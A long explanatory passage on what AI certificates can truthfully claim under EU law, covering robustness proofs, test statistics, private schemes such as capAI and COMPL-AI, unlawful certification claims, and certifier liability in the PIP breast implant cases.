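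A GDPR certificate covers the processing of personal data, not a product. The stadium decides why and how it uses spectators' faces, so it could seek a certificate for its checks for banned supporters. The company that sold it the software could seek one for processing it performs on the stadium's behalf, such as storing the images.

An organisation can use a GDPR certificate as part of its evidence that it meets certain GDPR duties, and authorities must take the certificate into account when they decide on a fine. Combined with binding commitments from the recipient, it can also provide the safeguards needed to send data outside the EU. But it does not reduce the organisation's responsibility or limit what the authorities may investigate, so a certified stadium that scanned faces unlawfully could still be fined.

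The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 gives certificates a similar official basis. The Commission adopts certification schemes, usually after the EU's cybersecurity agency has drafted them, and each scheme offers one or more of the assurance levels "basic", "substantial" and "high". A scheme may let manufacturers assess their own products at the basic level. At the high level, a national authority issues the certificate, approves it or delegates the decision. The first scheme, EUCC, covers products such as smart cards and has applied since February 2025. Every member state must recognise its certificates.

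Cybersecurity certificates are voluntary unless another law requires them. A certificate from a scheme cited in the Official Journal can create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but a private security label cannot, even if its tests are harder.

### Where private certificates have an effect

A private certificate can still be useful evidence. A provider that assesses its own CV-screening tool could add a university's test report to its technical documentation. If a market surveillance authority later questioned the tool's accuracy, the report might persuade it, especially if it explained how the university chose the test applicants and counted the errors. The authority could decide how much weight the report deserved. A certificate without methods or results would add little.

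Contracts can give a private certificate direct legal consequences. If a bank's contract requires a supplier to keep its AIUC-1 certificate, losing the certificate may be a breach, and the bank may be able to end the agreement or claim damages. A court would enforce the supplier's promise without having to decide whether AIUC-1 was a good standard.

Large buyers can make a certification scheme hard to avoid without any change in the law. Schellman reports that enterprise customers increasingly ask about AI governance when they choose suppliers. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry non-profit, announced that companies in its public registry could display the AIUC-1 mark. The registry already accepted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The alliance also contributed to AIUC-1, so the listing is not a fully independent endorsement.

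Public buyers in the EU have less freedom to require a particular label. Under the 2014 directive on public procurement, a city may require a specific label only if the label's criteria are relevant to the purchase, objectively verifiable and non-discriminatory. The label must also be open to all interested companies, and the company applying for it must not have decisive influence over whoever sets the criteria. The city must accept equivalent labels. A city buying a chatbot could therefore ask for evidence of security testing, but it could not insist on IEEE's mark and reject an equivalent one.

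A certificate can lower the cost of insurance. AIUC's chief executive told Fortune (2025) that AI systems that pass the audit could get better terms, much as drivers pay less to insure cars with airbags. Reinsurance News quotes the company as saying that audit results determine the cost and availability of cover. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first to obtain a policy backed by AIUC-1, and that the certification included more than 5,000 simulated attacks. A lower premium reflects what the insurer expects to pay under the policy, and the policy may exclude some of the harm an agent could do.

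### When a private certifier controls the market

A private scheme can become so important that EU law limits how its owner may run it. In *Fra.bo* (C-171/11), an Italian maker of copper fittings for water and gas pipes wanted to sell them in Germany. DVGW, a private German association, certified the fittings in 2000. It later introduced a 3,000-hour test, and in 2005 it cancelled the certificate because the company had not supplied a positive result. DVGW had also rejected a report from an Italian laboratory that it had not accredited.

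Fra.bo argued that DVGW had broken the rule on free movement of goods between member states. DVGW replied that the rule binds states, not private associations. In July 2012 the Court of Justice held that it did apply to DVGW's standards and certification. The Court reasoned that German law presumed fittings with DVGW's certificate met the national requirements, and that Fra.bo had no practical alternative for getting its fittings approved. Losing the certificate also severely restricted sales, because almost all German customers bought only certified fittings. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether the 3,000-hour test was justified.

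The AI Act gives no presumption of conformity to certificates from any of the private AI schemes described here. Popularity with buyers would probably not be enough to bring a scheme under the *Fra.bo* ruling, because the Court also relied on the effect that German law gave to the certificate. But if a member state presumed that AI agents with one private certificate met a national rule on security, and customers stopped buying agents without it, the scheme's owner might have to justify a requirement that kept out agents tested in another member state. Much AI is supplied as an online service rather than as goods, but the Court has long applied the free movement of services to some private associations' rules as well.

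### The mask certificates of 2020

In spring 2020, European hospitals and governments urgently needed respirator masks, and some of the masks offered to them came with official-looking certificates that had no legal value. Under EU law, a mask meant to protect its wearer from a dangerous virus must be examined by a notified body designated for personal protective equipment. Some of the certificates came from firms that member states had notified only for other products, such as machinery.

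These documents were harder to spot than forgeries because a real firm had issued them. They could include a genuine notified-body number and headings such as "certificate of compliance". A hospital that checked only whether the firm existed or was a notified body would have found nothing wrong.

The European Safety Federation, a trade association for suppliers of protective equipment, published examples to warn buyers. The Commission directed buyers to NANDO, its database of notified bodies, where they could check whether a body was designated for protective equipment. In March 2020 the EU's anti-fraud office opened an inquiry into fake COVID-19 products. In June Britain's Health and Safety Executive warned that masks made to the Chinese KN95 standard often came with fraudulent paperwork, and told employers not to rely on the masks as protective equipment.

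To get masks to hospitals faster, market surveillance authorities could lawfully allow them on sale before their assessment was complete. The Commission recommended this on 13 March 2020 for protective equipment that gave adequate protection. The authorities had to make that decision, and a certificate from a firm notified for machinery could not replace it.

Buyers of AI could make the same mistake if a firm notified only to assess lifts examined the stadium software and put its real notified body number on a private certificate.

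## What can a university or company truthfully certify about an AI system?

A university or company can truthfully certify whatever it has proved, measured or checked about an AI system, as long as it states which of these it did and which version it examined. It cannot truthfully certify that a system is safe in general, because no proof or test covers every way people might use it.

People use the word "certificate" for four different things:

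| Kind | Example for the stadium software | What has to be true | Who may issue it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical guarantee | A proof that small changes to a photograph cannot change the software's answer | The proof is valid, its assumptions hold, and the software runs the method that the proof describes | Anyone |
| Test report | A count of false matches among 3,000 spectators | The tester ran the tests as described and left out no results | Anyone who did the testing |
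| Judgement against published criteria | A university's finding that the software stays within the university's limit on false matches | The evidence shows that the system meets each criterion | Anyone, though a scheme owner can restrict the use of its scheme's name |
| Legal attestation | A notified body's certificate, or the provider's declaration of conformity | The issuer has the legal authority, has followed the legal procedure and has grounds for its conclusion | Only those whom the law names |

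A reader who knows enough mathematics can check a proof without trusting its author, but has to trust the tester behind a test report or repeat the tests. A judgement also depends on the criteria. Two honest laboratories could measure the same error rate and reach opposite verdicts because one accepts one false match per thousand spectators and the other doesn't.

A university or company can issue a proof, a test report or an assessment based on its own criteria without anyone's permission. Only a notified body can issue the certificate that the AI Act requires for some systems.

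Machine-learning researchers add to the confusion by calling a system "certified" when they have proved something about it mathematically, even if no outside assessor has seen it.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose a laboratory tests the stadium software on 3,000 randomly chosen spectators who aren't banned, and the software flags none of them. The laboratory can truthfully report zero false matches in 3,000 trials, but it can't conclude that the software never makes a false match.

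If the true rate of false matches is p, the chance of seeing no false matches in 3,000 independent trials is (1 − p)^3000. This chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, a run with no false matches would happen less than one time in 20. Statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this bound after any run with no false matches.

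If customers then use the software on a million similar spectators a day, a false-match rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 people wrongly flagged daily. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot rule out 1,000. To lower the bound to one in a million, the laboratory would need about three million trials without a false match.

The calculation assumes the trials are independent. Three thousand photographs of the same 30 people would be much weaker evidence, because the software would tend to get all the pictures of one person right or all of them wrong.

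The bound also assumes that later use resembles the test. If the laboratory photographed its spectators in dry daylight, the bound doesn't apply to a rainy evening match. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) warn in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance.

Deliberate attacks are a harder problem, because ordinary spectators don't try to fool the software. An attacker might search for a pattern to print on a scarf that makes the software mistake its wearer for a banned supporter. That pattern might never appear in 3,000 random trials, or even three million, but still cause a false match every time someone wears the scarf.

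A new version of the software also needs new evidence, because an update can reduce errors on average and still introduce one that the old version never made. Bisconti and Galisai recommend that providers decide in advance which changes will trigger a new evaluation. They also suggest that laboratories report how much results vary between runs and between computers, since many AI systems can give different outputs for the same input.

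### What a mathematical certificate guarantees

Researchers have proposed many defences against attacks on image classifiers, but stronger attacks later broke many of them. Some researchers therefore look for defences they can prove will work. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out exactly how much protection one such method gives.

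Randomised smoothing starts with an ordinary classifier and one image. A computer makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each and asks the classifier what every copy shows. The most common answer becomes the answer of a new, "smoothed" classifier. The mathematics then gives a radius r within which no change to the original image can alter that answer:

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

- r is the size of change that the guarantee covers. To measure a change, square the difference in each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.
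- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise, which is the same for every pixel value.
- pA is a lower bound on the probability that the ordinary classifier gives the most common answer for a noisy copy.
- pB is an upper bound on the probability that it gives any particular other answer.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of the curve lies below 1.28. Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

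With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. On the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale, an attacker limited to that radius could change a single pixel value by about 163 steps, or 1,000 of them by about five steps each.

The proof considers the worst case. When an attacker changes the image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies also moves slightly, and most of it still overlaps with the old cloud. Cohen and colleagues looked for the classifier that would stop answering A soonest as the cloud moves, among all those that answer A with probability at least pA. That classifier divides the possible images with a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Even for that classifier, A remains the most common answer until the change reaches r. No other classifier with the same probabilities can do worse, so the formula holds whatever happens inside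 the network.

The guarantee is that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. If the smoothed software mistakes an innocent spectator for a banned one, it will make the same mistake for every slightly altered copy of the photograph. A new camera angle or a hat will usually change the picture by far more than the radius. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, one image at a time. It doesn't cover what the stewards do after an alert, so a "certified" classifier can still be part of an unsafe system.

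It isn't quite certain either, because nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per large photograph and left up to a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was wrong. Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same answer, they support a radius of only about 4σ, by the same arithmetic as in the spectator test.

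On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 gave correct and provably stable answers for 49% of images. Their best classifier for a radius of 3 did so for 12%. It was also less accurate when the images were not under attack, with 44% correct compared with 67% for the first classifier.

Newer methods are faster and work on larger models. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes a network that doesn't rely on random noise. Its output can never change by more than its input does, so the clearer its answer, the more an attacker has to change the image to overturn it. Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The new ones have one to two billion, and their certified accuracy on ImageNet is up to 8% higher at a radius of 1.

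Chatbots are harder to certify because they can give endlessly many answers. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts smoothing to models that answer questions about images. A second model classifies each answer as "harmful" or "harmless", and the certificate covers the majority verdict. The method needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer noisy copies than the original analysis called for. But it protects only against changes to the image, so an attacker can still reword the question. The majority verdict can also be "harmless" when many of the answers are harmful.

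The proof also assumes that the judge errs equally often in both directions. Suppose the judge labels 30% of harmful answers as harmless but never labels a harmless answer as harmful. If only 40% of the answers are harmless, the judge will label 58% as harmless, and the method could wrongly certify that most answers are harmless. Such a certificate should therefore report both of the judge's error rates.

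### What capAI and COMPL-AI check

*capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022) is an academic procedure built around the AI Act, mainly for providers that assess their own high-risk systems. Its 40-item checklist covers the system from design to retirement. For example, a data scientist records how the model performs on extreme values and protected attributes such as sex, and the product owner describes how users can complain. The answers go into a confidential internal review, a datasheet for the EU database and an optional public scorecard.

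The checklist is good at exposing questions that nobody in the company has considered. However, the company sets the performance criteria and records whether the model meets them. The provider of a CV-screening tool could complete all 40 items honestly and still set a lax limit on bias.

*capAI* makes the ambitious legal claim that its procedure "satisfies all requirements for conformity assessments based on internal control", meaning self-assessment. But the claim refers to the Commission's proposal, not the law that Parliament and Council adopted two years later, and Jacobs and colleagues point out that the work relies on an earlier draft. The list of what the procedure covers in a self-assessment also omits the quality management system, which a provider must verify under Annex VI. A provider could use the checklist as a worksheet today, but would have to compare it with the amended Act.

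Floridi and colleagues also acknowledge that test conditions may not match real use, and that a company under audit may withhold information or temporarily change how its system behaves.

COMPL-AI tests language models directly. Its developers, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, work at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. In *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), they translated the EU AI Act into technical requirements and ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models, all of which newer ones have since overtaken. In a first-page footnote, they warn that COMPL-AI is "not an official auditing software" and that nobody should read its results as legally binding.

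GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, 0.84 out of 1. That score is an average, so the model's 0.98 for social and environmental well-being helped to offset its 0.68 for diversity and fairness. Under the law, a provider must meet every requirement that applies to it, so a score of 0.84 does not mean that the model was 84% compliant.

Some of the scores also reflect the tests more than the models. All 12 models got full marks for protecting users' privacy, because the benchmark could not detect memorised personal data in any of them, and zero for traceability, because none had a built-in watermark. Guldimann and colleagues gave no score for explainability because they found no adequate measure of it. They also tested each model without the human oversight and other safeguards that a finished product might have.

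One test asks a model in 74 different ways whether it is human. A model that denies being human every time gets a perfect score. Even if the 74 questions were a random sample of what users ask, a perfect score would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 4%.

When ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI launched *COMPL-AI*, a Commission spokesperson welcomed it as a "first step" in translating the Act into technical requirements (INSAIT, 2024). This encouragement gave the scores no legal effect. The developers have since begun to replace the benchmarks with harder ones and plan to cover part of the code of practice for general-purpose models. They caution on the project page that scores from the old and new versions are not directly comparable, even on the same benchmark. Anyone who quotes a score should therefore give the versions of both the test suite and the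 model.

Other researchers are studying whether language models could do some of the judging. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, and legal experts marked which articles of the Act each system violated. The benchmark measures how well other models reproduce the experts' labels. A model that did so perfectly would be useful for reviewing paperwork, but it would not have examined a real system.

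### What an honest certificate contains

A good certificate gives readers enough detail to work out whether it applies to them. For the stadium software, a university might include the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Version 4.2, with the alert threshold at 0.8 and the stadium's present cameras |
| Intended use | Finding banned supporters at the gates, where two stewards confirm each match |
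| Criteria | The software may flag at most one innocent spectator in 500 and miss at most one banned supporter in eight |
| Method | The university photographed 3,000 randomly chosen spectators and 200 volunteers who played banned supporters, on six dry afternoons |
| Access | The university ran the software itself but did not see the source code or the training data |
| Results with uncertainty | No false matches (95% upper bound: 0.1%), and 12 missed volunteers, or 6% (95% interval: 3% to 10%) |
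| Not tested | Rain, darkness, face coverings and deliberate attacks |
| Funding and conflicts | The provider paid a fixed fee in advance and could not block publication; none of the testers has a financial interest in it |
| Expiry and withdrawal | The certificate lasts 12 months, and ends earlier if the provider changes the model or threshold, or if new evidence shows that the software no longer meets the criteria |

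The issuer has to justify its criteria for the particular use. Bisconti and Galisai argue that general AI standards cannot set one error limit for every sector, since a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They also propose that providers publish which functions they have evaluated and which interactions they have not yet tested. Universities could do the same, although clients may dislike having the gaps published.

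Who controls publication of the test results matters as much as who pays for the tests. If a company can commission five tests and release only the one its product passed, the published evidence can be badly misleading even if every report is accurate.

### Rewriting "certified safe and AI Act compliant"

This phrase leaves out who certified the system, what "safe" means and which requirements the system meets. With the results above, the university could write instead:

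> In March 2028, our laboratory tested version 4.2 of this face-recognition software at one stadium in dry daylight. It met our published limits on false matches and missed supporters. We did not test it in rain, in darkness or against deliberate attack. This is a private certificate and not part of the conformity assessment under the EU AI Act.

The provider could add a separate sentence about the law:

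> We have declared that version 4.2 meets the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and a notified body has issued the certificate that the Act requires.

It should then give the notified body's name and number, the certificate number and the expiry date. These statements are less impressive than the original phrase, but a buyer can check them.

In December 2026, a claim of AI Act compliance needs even more care. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendment added new prohibited categories of AI. A certificate of "AI Act compliance" from spring 2026 therefore refers to an older version of the law. A company that has prepared early could truthfully write that it has checked a named version of its CV-screening tool against Articles 8 to 15 as amended in July 2026, which will apply to the tool from 2 December 2027.

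### How to check a certificate

1. Find out what the certificate covers. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report, lists products, services, processes, management systems, organisations and persons as possible objects of assessment.

2. Decide whether it is a proof, a test report, a judgement against criteria or a legal attestation. If it combines several of these, check each part separately.

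3. Compare the version, settings and intended use with what the seller is offering. If the certificate has no version number, ask the issuer for one.

4. If the certificate claims legal effect, look up the issuer in the NANDO database. The entry must list the AI Act and the right codes for the system, or the relevant product law if the body is using the transitional rule for AI in regulated products. Check that the designation was valid on the date of the certificate and whether it still is.

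5. Ask the notified body to confirm that it issued the certificate and has not suspended or withdrawn it, because a forger can copy a real number. For many Annex III systems, you can also find the certificate in the EU database.

6. If the issuer advertises accreditation, search the register of the national accreditation body, such as DAkkS in Germany. Open the issuer's scope of accreditation and look for the exact standard or scheme on the certificate.

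7. Ask for the full report. Look for the number of trials, how the tester chose them, every failure and the uncertainty. If there were no failures, divide three by the number of trials and multiply by the number of times you expect to use the system. The result is roughly how many failures the test cannot rule out.

8. Find out who paid, who chose the tests and whether the client could suppress a bad result.

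9. Check the expiry date, and ask the provider what it has changed since the assessment. Repeat this after each major update.

If the issuer will not share its criteria or results, a buyer cannot judge the certificate and should give it little weight.

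## Which certification claims are unlawful, and who is liable when a certificate is wrong?

EU law forbids sellers from claiming an approval they never received, showing a quality mark without permission, or putting the CE marking on a product that isn't entitled to it. If a certificate is wrong, the provider remains liable for the product, and the certifier may also be liable if it was careless. National law determines when a certifier must compensate the people harmed, and claimants in Germany and France had very different results in the leading case, which concerned breast implants.

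### Misusing the CE marking

Article 48 of the AI Act subjects AI to the general CE marking rules in Article 30 of Regulation 765/2008. Only the manufacturer or its authorised representative may affix the marking, so neither a university nor a notified body can put it on somebody else's product. No other mark may attest that a product meets the EU requirements behind the CE marking. Companies may add private marks as long as these do not obscure the CE marking or mislead people about its meaning. A "CE-AI" badge would very likely break that rule.

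National authorities can fine the provider of a high-risk system under Article 99 for omitting the marking or affixing it wrongly, and can also restrict sales under Article 83. The fine can reach €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The same ceilings apply to notified bodies that break the rules on independence, subcontracting or the conduct of assessments. A company that gives misleading information in reply to a request from an authority or notified body risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

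A maker that puts a CE marking on its spam filter would probably not face these fines, because the AI Act's marking duties apply only to providers of high-risk systems. Doing so would still break Regulation 765/2008, which leaves the penalties to member states and allows criminal ones for serious cases.

### False approvals and borrowed quality marks

Article 2(9) of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, leaves other EU consumer-protection law intact, including the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which governs what businesses tell consumers. Annex I of the directive lists practices that are always unfair, so an authority doesn't have to show that a claim changed anyone's decision. They include displaying a trust mark or quality mark without the necessary authorisation, and claiming that a public or private body has approved, endorsed or authorised a product when it has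 not, or making such a claim without complying with the terms of the approval.

Since September 2026, the list has also included presenting a feature as special when the law requires it of all products in the category. For example, a toy maker cannot advertise the CE marking on its talking bear as an advantage over competitors, because every toy on sale in the EU must have one.

Claims outside the list are unlawful if they are likely to mislead the average consumer and affect a buying decision. Courts and authorities can require the seller to produce evidence for a factual claim.

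A stadium is a business, not a consumer, so it has to rely on a different law, the 2006 directive on misleading and comparative advertising. This directive protects business buyers and competitors, but it has no list of banned claims. Unless national law goes further, someone has to show that the advertisement was likely to deceive and that it could affect buyers' behaviour or injure a competitor.

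### Three phrases

The phrase "AI Act certified" is false for an ordinary chatbot, because the Act requires no conformity assessment of it. For a CV-screening tool the phrase is misleading at best, since the provider does its own assessment and no notified body can certify the tool under the Act. The phrase could be more accurate for the stadium software once its provider held a notified body's certificate, but it would still suggest that the certificate covers the whole Act and every version of the software. If a company used the phrase to sell an unassessed app to consumers, an authority could treat it as a false claim of approval.

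"Tested by University X" is lawful if the university tested the version on sale, agreed to the use of its name and found nothing that buyers would want to know about. "Tested" doesn't strictly mean "approved", so the ban on false claims of approval may not cover it, but the general rule on misleading claims would. A seller that omitted the university's finding of an alarming error rate would probably break that rule, even though the university did test the product.

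Using an old test result may also be unlawful. In *ÖKO-Test Verlag* (C-690/17), a German consumer magazine objected to a toothpaste maker that was still using the magazine's "very good" label from 2005. The magazine had since published a test with new criteria, and the maker had changed the product's name and packaging. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that the magazine could rely on its trade mark if the label had a reputation and the maker was taking unfair advantage of it or damaging it without due cause. A university could be in a similar position if a provider kept the university's name on software that had changed since the test.

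The phrase "CE approved by us" is wrong whoever writes it. A notified body approves a quality management system or issues a certificate for a product, but the manufacturer affixes the marking and takes responsibility for it. If the phrase is on the product, it probably breaks Article 30 of Regulation 765/2008, which bans inscriptions likely to mislead people about what the CE marking means. On a website, it falls under advertising law. A seller that repeats the phrase is responsible for its own advertising, even if a consultant supplied the wording.

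### Could an "ethical AI" badge be a sustainability label?

Directive (EU) 2024/825, which has applied since 27 September 2026, bans sustainability labels unless a public authority established them or they are based on a qualifying certification scheme. The definition of a sustainability label covers any voluntary mark that promotes a product, process or business by its environmental or social characteristics. The recitals' examples of social characteristics include fair working conditions, respect for human rights, equal treatment and ethical commitments such as animal welfare.

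An "ethical AI" badge on a consumer app could well fall within that definition, especially if its criteria cover discrimination or the pay of people who label training data. This is an interpretation of the directive's wording, not a ruling. The counterargument is that the examples mostly describe how a company treats people while making a product, whereas many AI ethics criteria describe how the software behaves. That argument is weaker for a badge about bias, because equal treatment is one of the examples. A badge that promised only accuracy or security would probably fall outside the definition.

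If the badge is a sustainability label, its scheme must publish its requirements, develop them in consultation with experts and stakeholders, and admit all traders that can meet them on fair terms. It must also be able to suspend or withdraw the label. A third party independent of both the scheme owner and the trader must monitor compliance, which is the hardest condition for small schemes to meet. A university that wrote the criteria, tested the app and awarded its own badge would fail this condition, however good its tests were. It could keep its criteria and have an independent body check compliance.

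The ban covers labels that traders show to consumers, so a badge used only to sell software to stadiums is outside it.

### Who may own a certification mark

A scheme owner can protect its label by registering it as a certification mark, a trade mark showing buyers that the owner has certified certain characteristics of a product. EU certification marks have existed since October 2017. The applicant must file rules that state which characteristics it certifies, who may use the mark, how the certifying body tests products and supervises use of the mark, and what sanctions apply. The EU's trade mark office does not check whether the criteria are demanding, so registration is not evidence of the certificate's quality.

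The owner of an EU certification mark may not carry on a business that supplies the kind of goods or services it certifies. A university that sells exam-grading software therefore could not own a certification mark for such software, and a developer of AI agents could not own one that certifies agents as safe. Similarly, under the Lanham Act, the US federal trade mark statute, anyone who believes the registration of a certification mark harms them can ask to have it cancelled if the owner produces or markets the goods or services to which the mark is applied. They can also do so if the owner does not control the mark's use, or refuses to certify someone whose product meets the standard.

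These rules prevent only one kind of conflict of interest. AIUC sells insurance for AI agents but does not supply the agents, so the rule on supply would not stop it from owning a certification mark for them. Zeltser's objection to its other roles would still apply.

An owner can avoid the ban on supply by registering an ordinary trade mark, but that may not protect a quality label. In *W. F. Gözze* (C-689/15), a German cotton association had registered a cotton flower as an ordinary mark and licensed it to textile makers as a sign of quality. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that this is not genuine use unless the mark also assures buyers that the goods come from a single undertaking responsible for their quality. An owner that makes no genuine use of a mark for five years can lose it.

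### TRUSTe: a certifier that skipped its checks

Certifiers can also break the law by making false claims about their own work. TRUSTe, a US company, sold privacy seals to websites and told the public that it re-examined every certified company each year. In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013.

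The FTC also objected because TRUSTe, which had become a for-profit company in 2008, recertified clients whose privacy policies still called it a non-profit. The FTC said this gave those clients the means to deceive consumers. One commissioner dissented from this part of the case.

In a settlement with the FTC that became final in March 2015, TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its procedures and corporate status. The FTC did not have to show that any certified website had mishandled personal data, because the false statement concerned TRUSTe's own checks. An AI certifier that advertises quarterly tests but runs them once a year could face the same charge, even if the systems it certified had no faults.

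### The PIP breast implants

Misleading claims about certificates usually lead to fines or injunctions. The fullest body of European case law on whether a notified body must compensate injured people concerns breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors, reports that PIP sold almost a million defective implants between 2001 and 2010. About 30,000 French women were affected, and more than 18,000 had had their implants removed by 2018.

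PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. In 1997 it approved PIP's quality system for designing, making and checking implants, according to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court. In 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into the highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also examined the design dossier and certified the design. The dossier named an approved silicone gel from the supplier Nusil, but from October 2002 PIP filled many implants with an unauthorised gel.

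TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance. Before each one, PIP switched production to the approved gel and hid all traces of the unapproved gel, according to *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. TÜV Rheinland found no breach of the rules in 13 inspections. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP was in liquidation before the end of the month. Because the manufacturer was insolvent, many of the women sued the certifier instead.

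#### What the EU Court decided in *Schmitt*

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have discovered the unapproved silicone if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German court asked the EU's Court of Justice what medical device law required of a notified body.

In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, the body had to take all the steps needed to fulfil its obligations, such as checking whether the manufacturer was following its approved quality system.

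The Court also held that the purpose of notified bodies' involvement in the procedure is to protect the devices' end users. But it left national law to govern when a careless body must compensate them. National rules must not make EU rights practically impossible to enforce, or harder to enforce than similar domestic rights.

#### Germany: liability in principle

The Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, as DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017) reported. The court later explained that the lower courts had found no breach of duty in her case, so it had not needed to decide whether a notified body could be liable to patients at all.

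The Bundesgerichtshof decided that question in February 2020, in a case where a health insurer wanted TÜV Rheinland to repay €50,287.15 for operations on 26 women. The court ruled that the women had no claim under TÜV Rheinland's contract with PIP, because PIP had signed it to get its implants onto the market, not to protect patients. However, the court also held that the rules on notified bodies exist partly to protect individual patients, so a notified body that culpably breaks them can be liable in tort, the law of compensation for wrongful harm.

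The court's reasoning also fits AI. If a notified body were liable only to the manufacturer, it could be sued for being too strict but never for being too lenient. The court added that certification takes the place of approval by a public authority, and that an authority could be liable for its own failures. It sent the case back to Nuremberg's appeal court to decide whether TÜV Rheinland had broken the rules and caused the damage.

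#### France: the missing gel

French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that judgment, and the Cour de cassation ordered a new hearing in 2018, as the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts. In January 2021 the appeal court in Versailles issued a decision that TÜV Rheinland later cited in its favour. A month later, the Cour d'appel (2021) in Aix-en-Provence became the first French appeal court to hold the company liable. The Paris court also held it liable in May, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

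The Aix judgment relied on PIP's purchasing records. In 2004 PIP bought no Nusil gel, yet it made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain it. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unauthorised gel from the database but had not falsified the Nusil entries. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked the purchasing department, so they had reason to read the records that contained this evidence.

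TÜV Rheinland replied that matching gel orders to implants would have required complicated accounting, since PIP made several products and held inventory. It argued that such a check made sense only if there was already reason for suspicion. It also pointed out that until late 2009 PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other manufacturers'.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the Aix court's finding of breach. It accepted that the missing purchases were themselves the warning sign and justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unauthorised gel only when they knew auditors were coming. Asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered would also have confirmed that PIP was using something else. The court also upheld the liability of TÜV Rheinland's French sister company, which had carried out audits as a subcontractor.

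But the Cour de cassation annulled the award of damages and sent the remaining questions to the appeal court in Lyon. The Aix judges had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the discrepancy in November 2004.

TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stresses that the criminal courts had found the company to be a victim of PIP's fraud, and that its role was to verify procedures, not to test finished implants. Both points are true, but neither rebuts the finding about the gel, because an auditor deceived by a fraud can still have missed an obvious clue to it.

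The payments reported so far are modest for each person. *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (Reuters, February 2023) described an Aix ruling that awarded 13 women an average of €16,555. *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (Implant Register, 2024) reported an order to compensate 605 of 1,319 claimants, most of them from Britain, with a total of just over €10 million, a similar amount per person. TÜV Rheinland's lawyer recommended an appeal. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, report that in two further rulings in 2024 the Cour de cassation again accepted that the certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have revealed the defect.

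The highest courts of France and Germany therefore disagree less than the results suggest. Both accept that a notified body can be liable to patients. The French judges had findings from a criminal investigation about what the auditors could have seen, while the German court in Schmitt's case was bound by a finding that TÜV Rheinland had done nothing wrong.

### What an AI certifier would have to notice

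*Schmitt* interpreted a medical devices directive that the EU has since replaced, so it does not directly bind courts in AI Act cases. But the AI Act gives notified bodies similar duties, including to carry out audits after certification and to act when a system no longer meets the requirements. A court could well adopt the same rule, that notified bodies must investigate warning signs but have no general duty to search for fraud.

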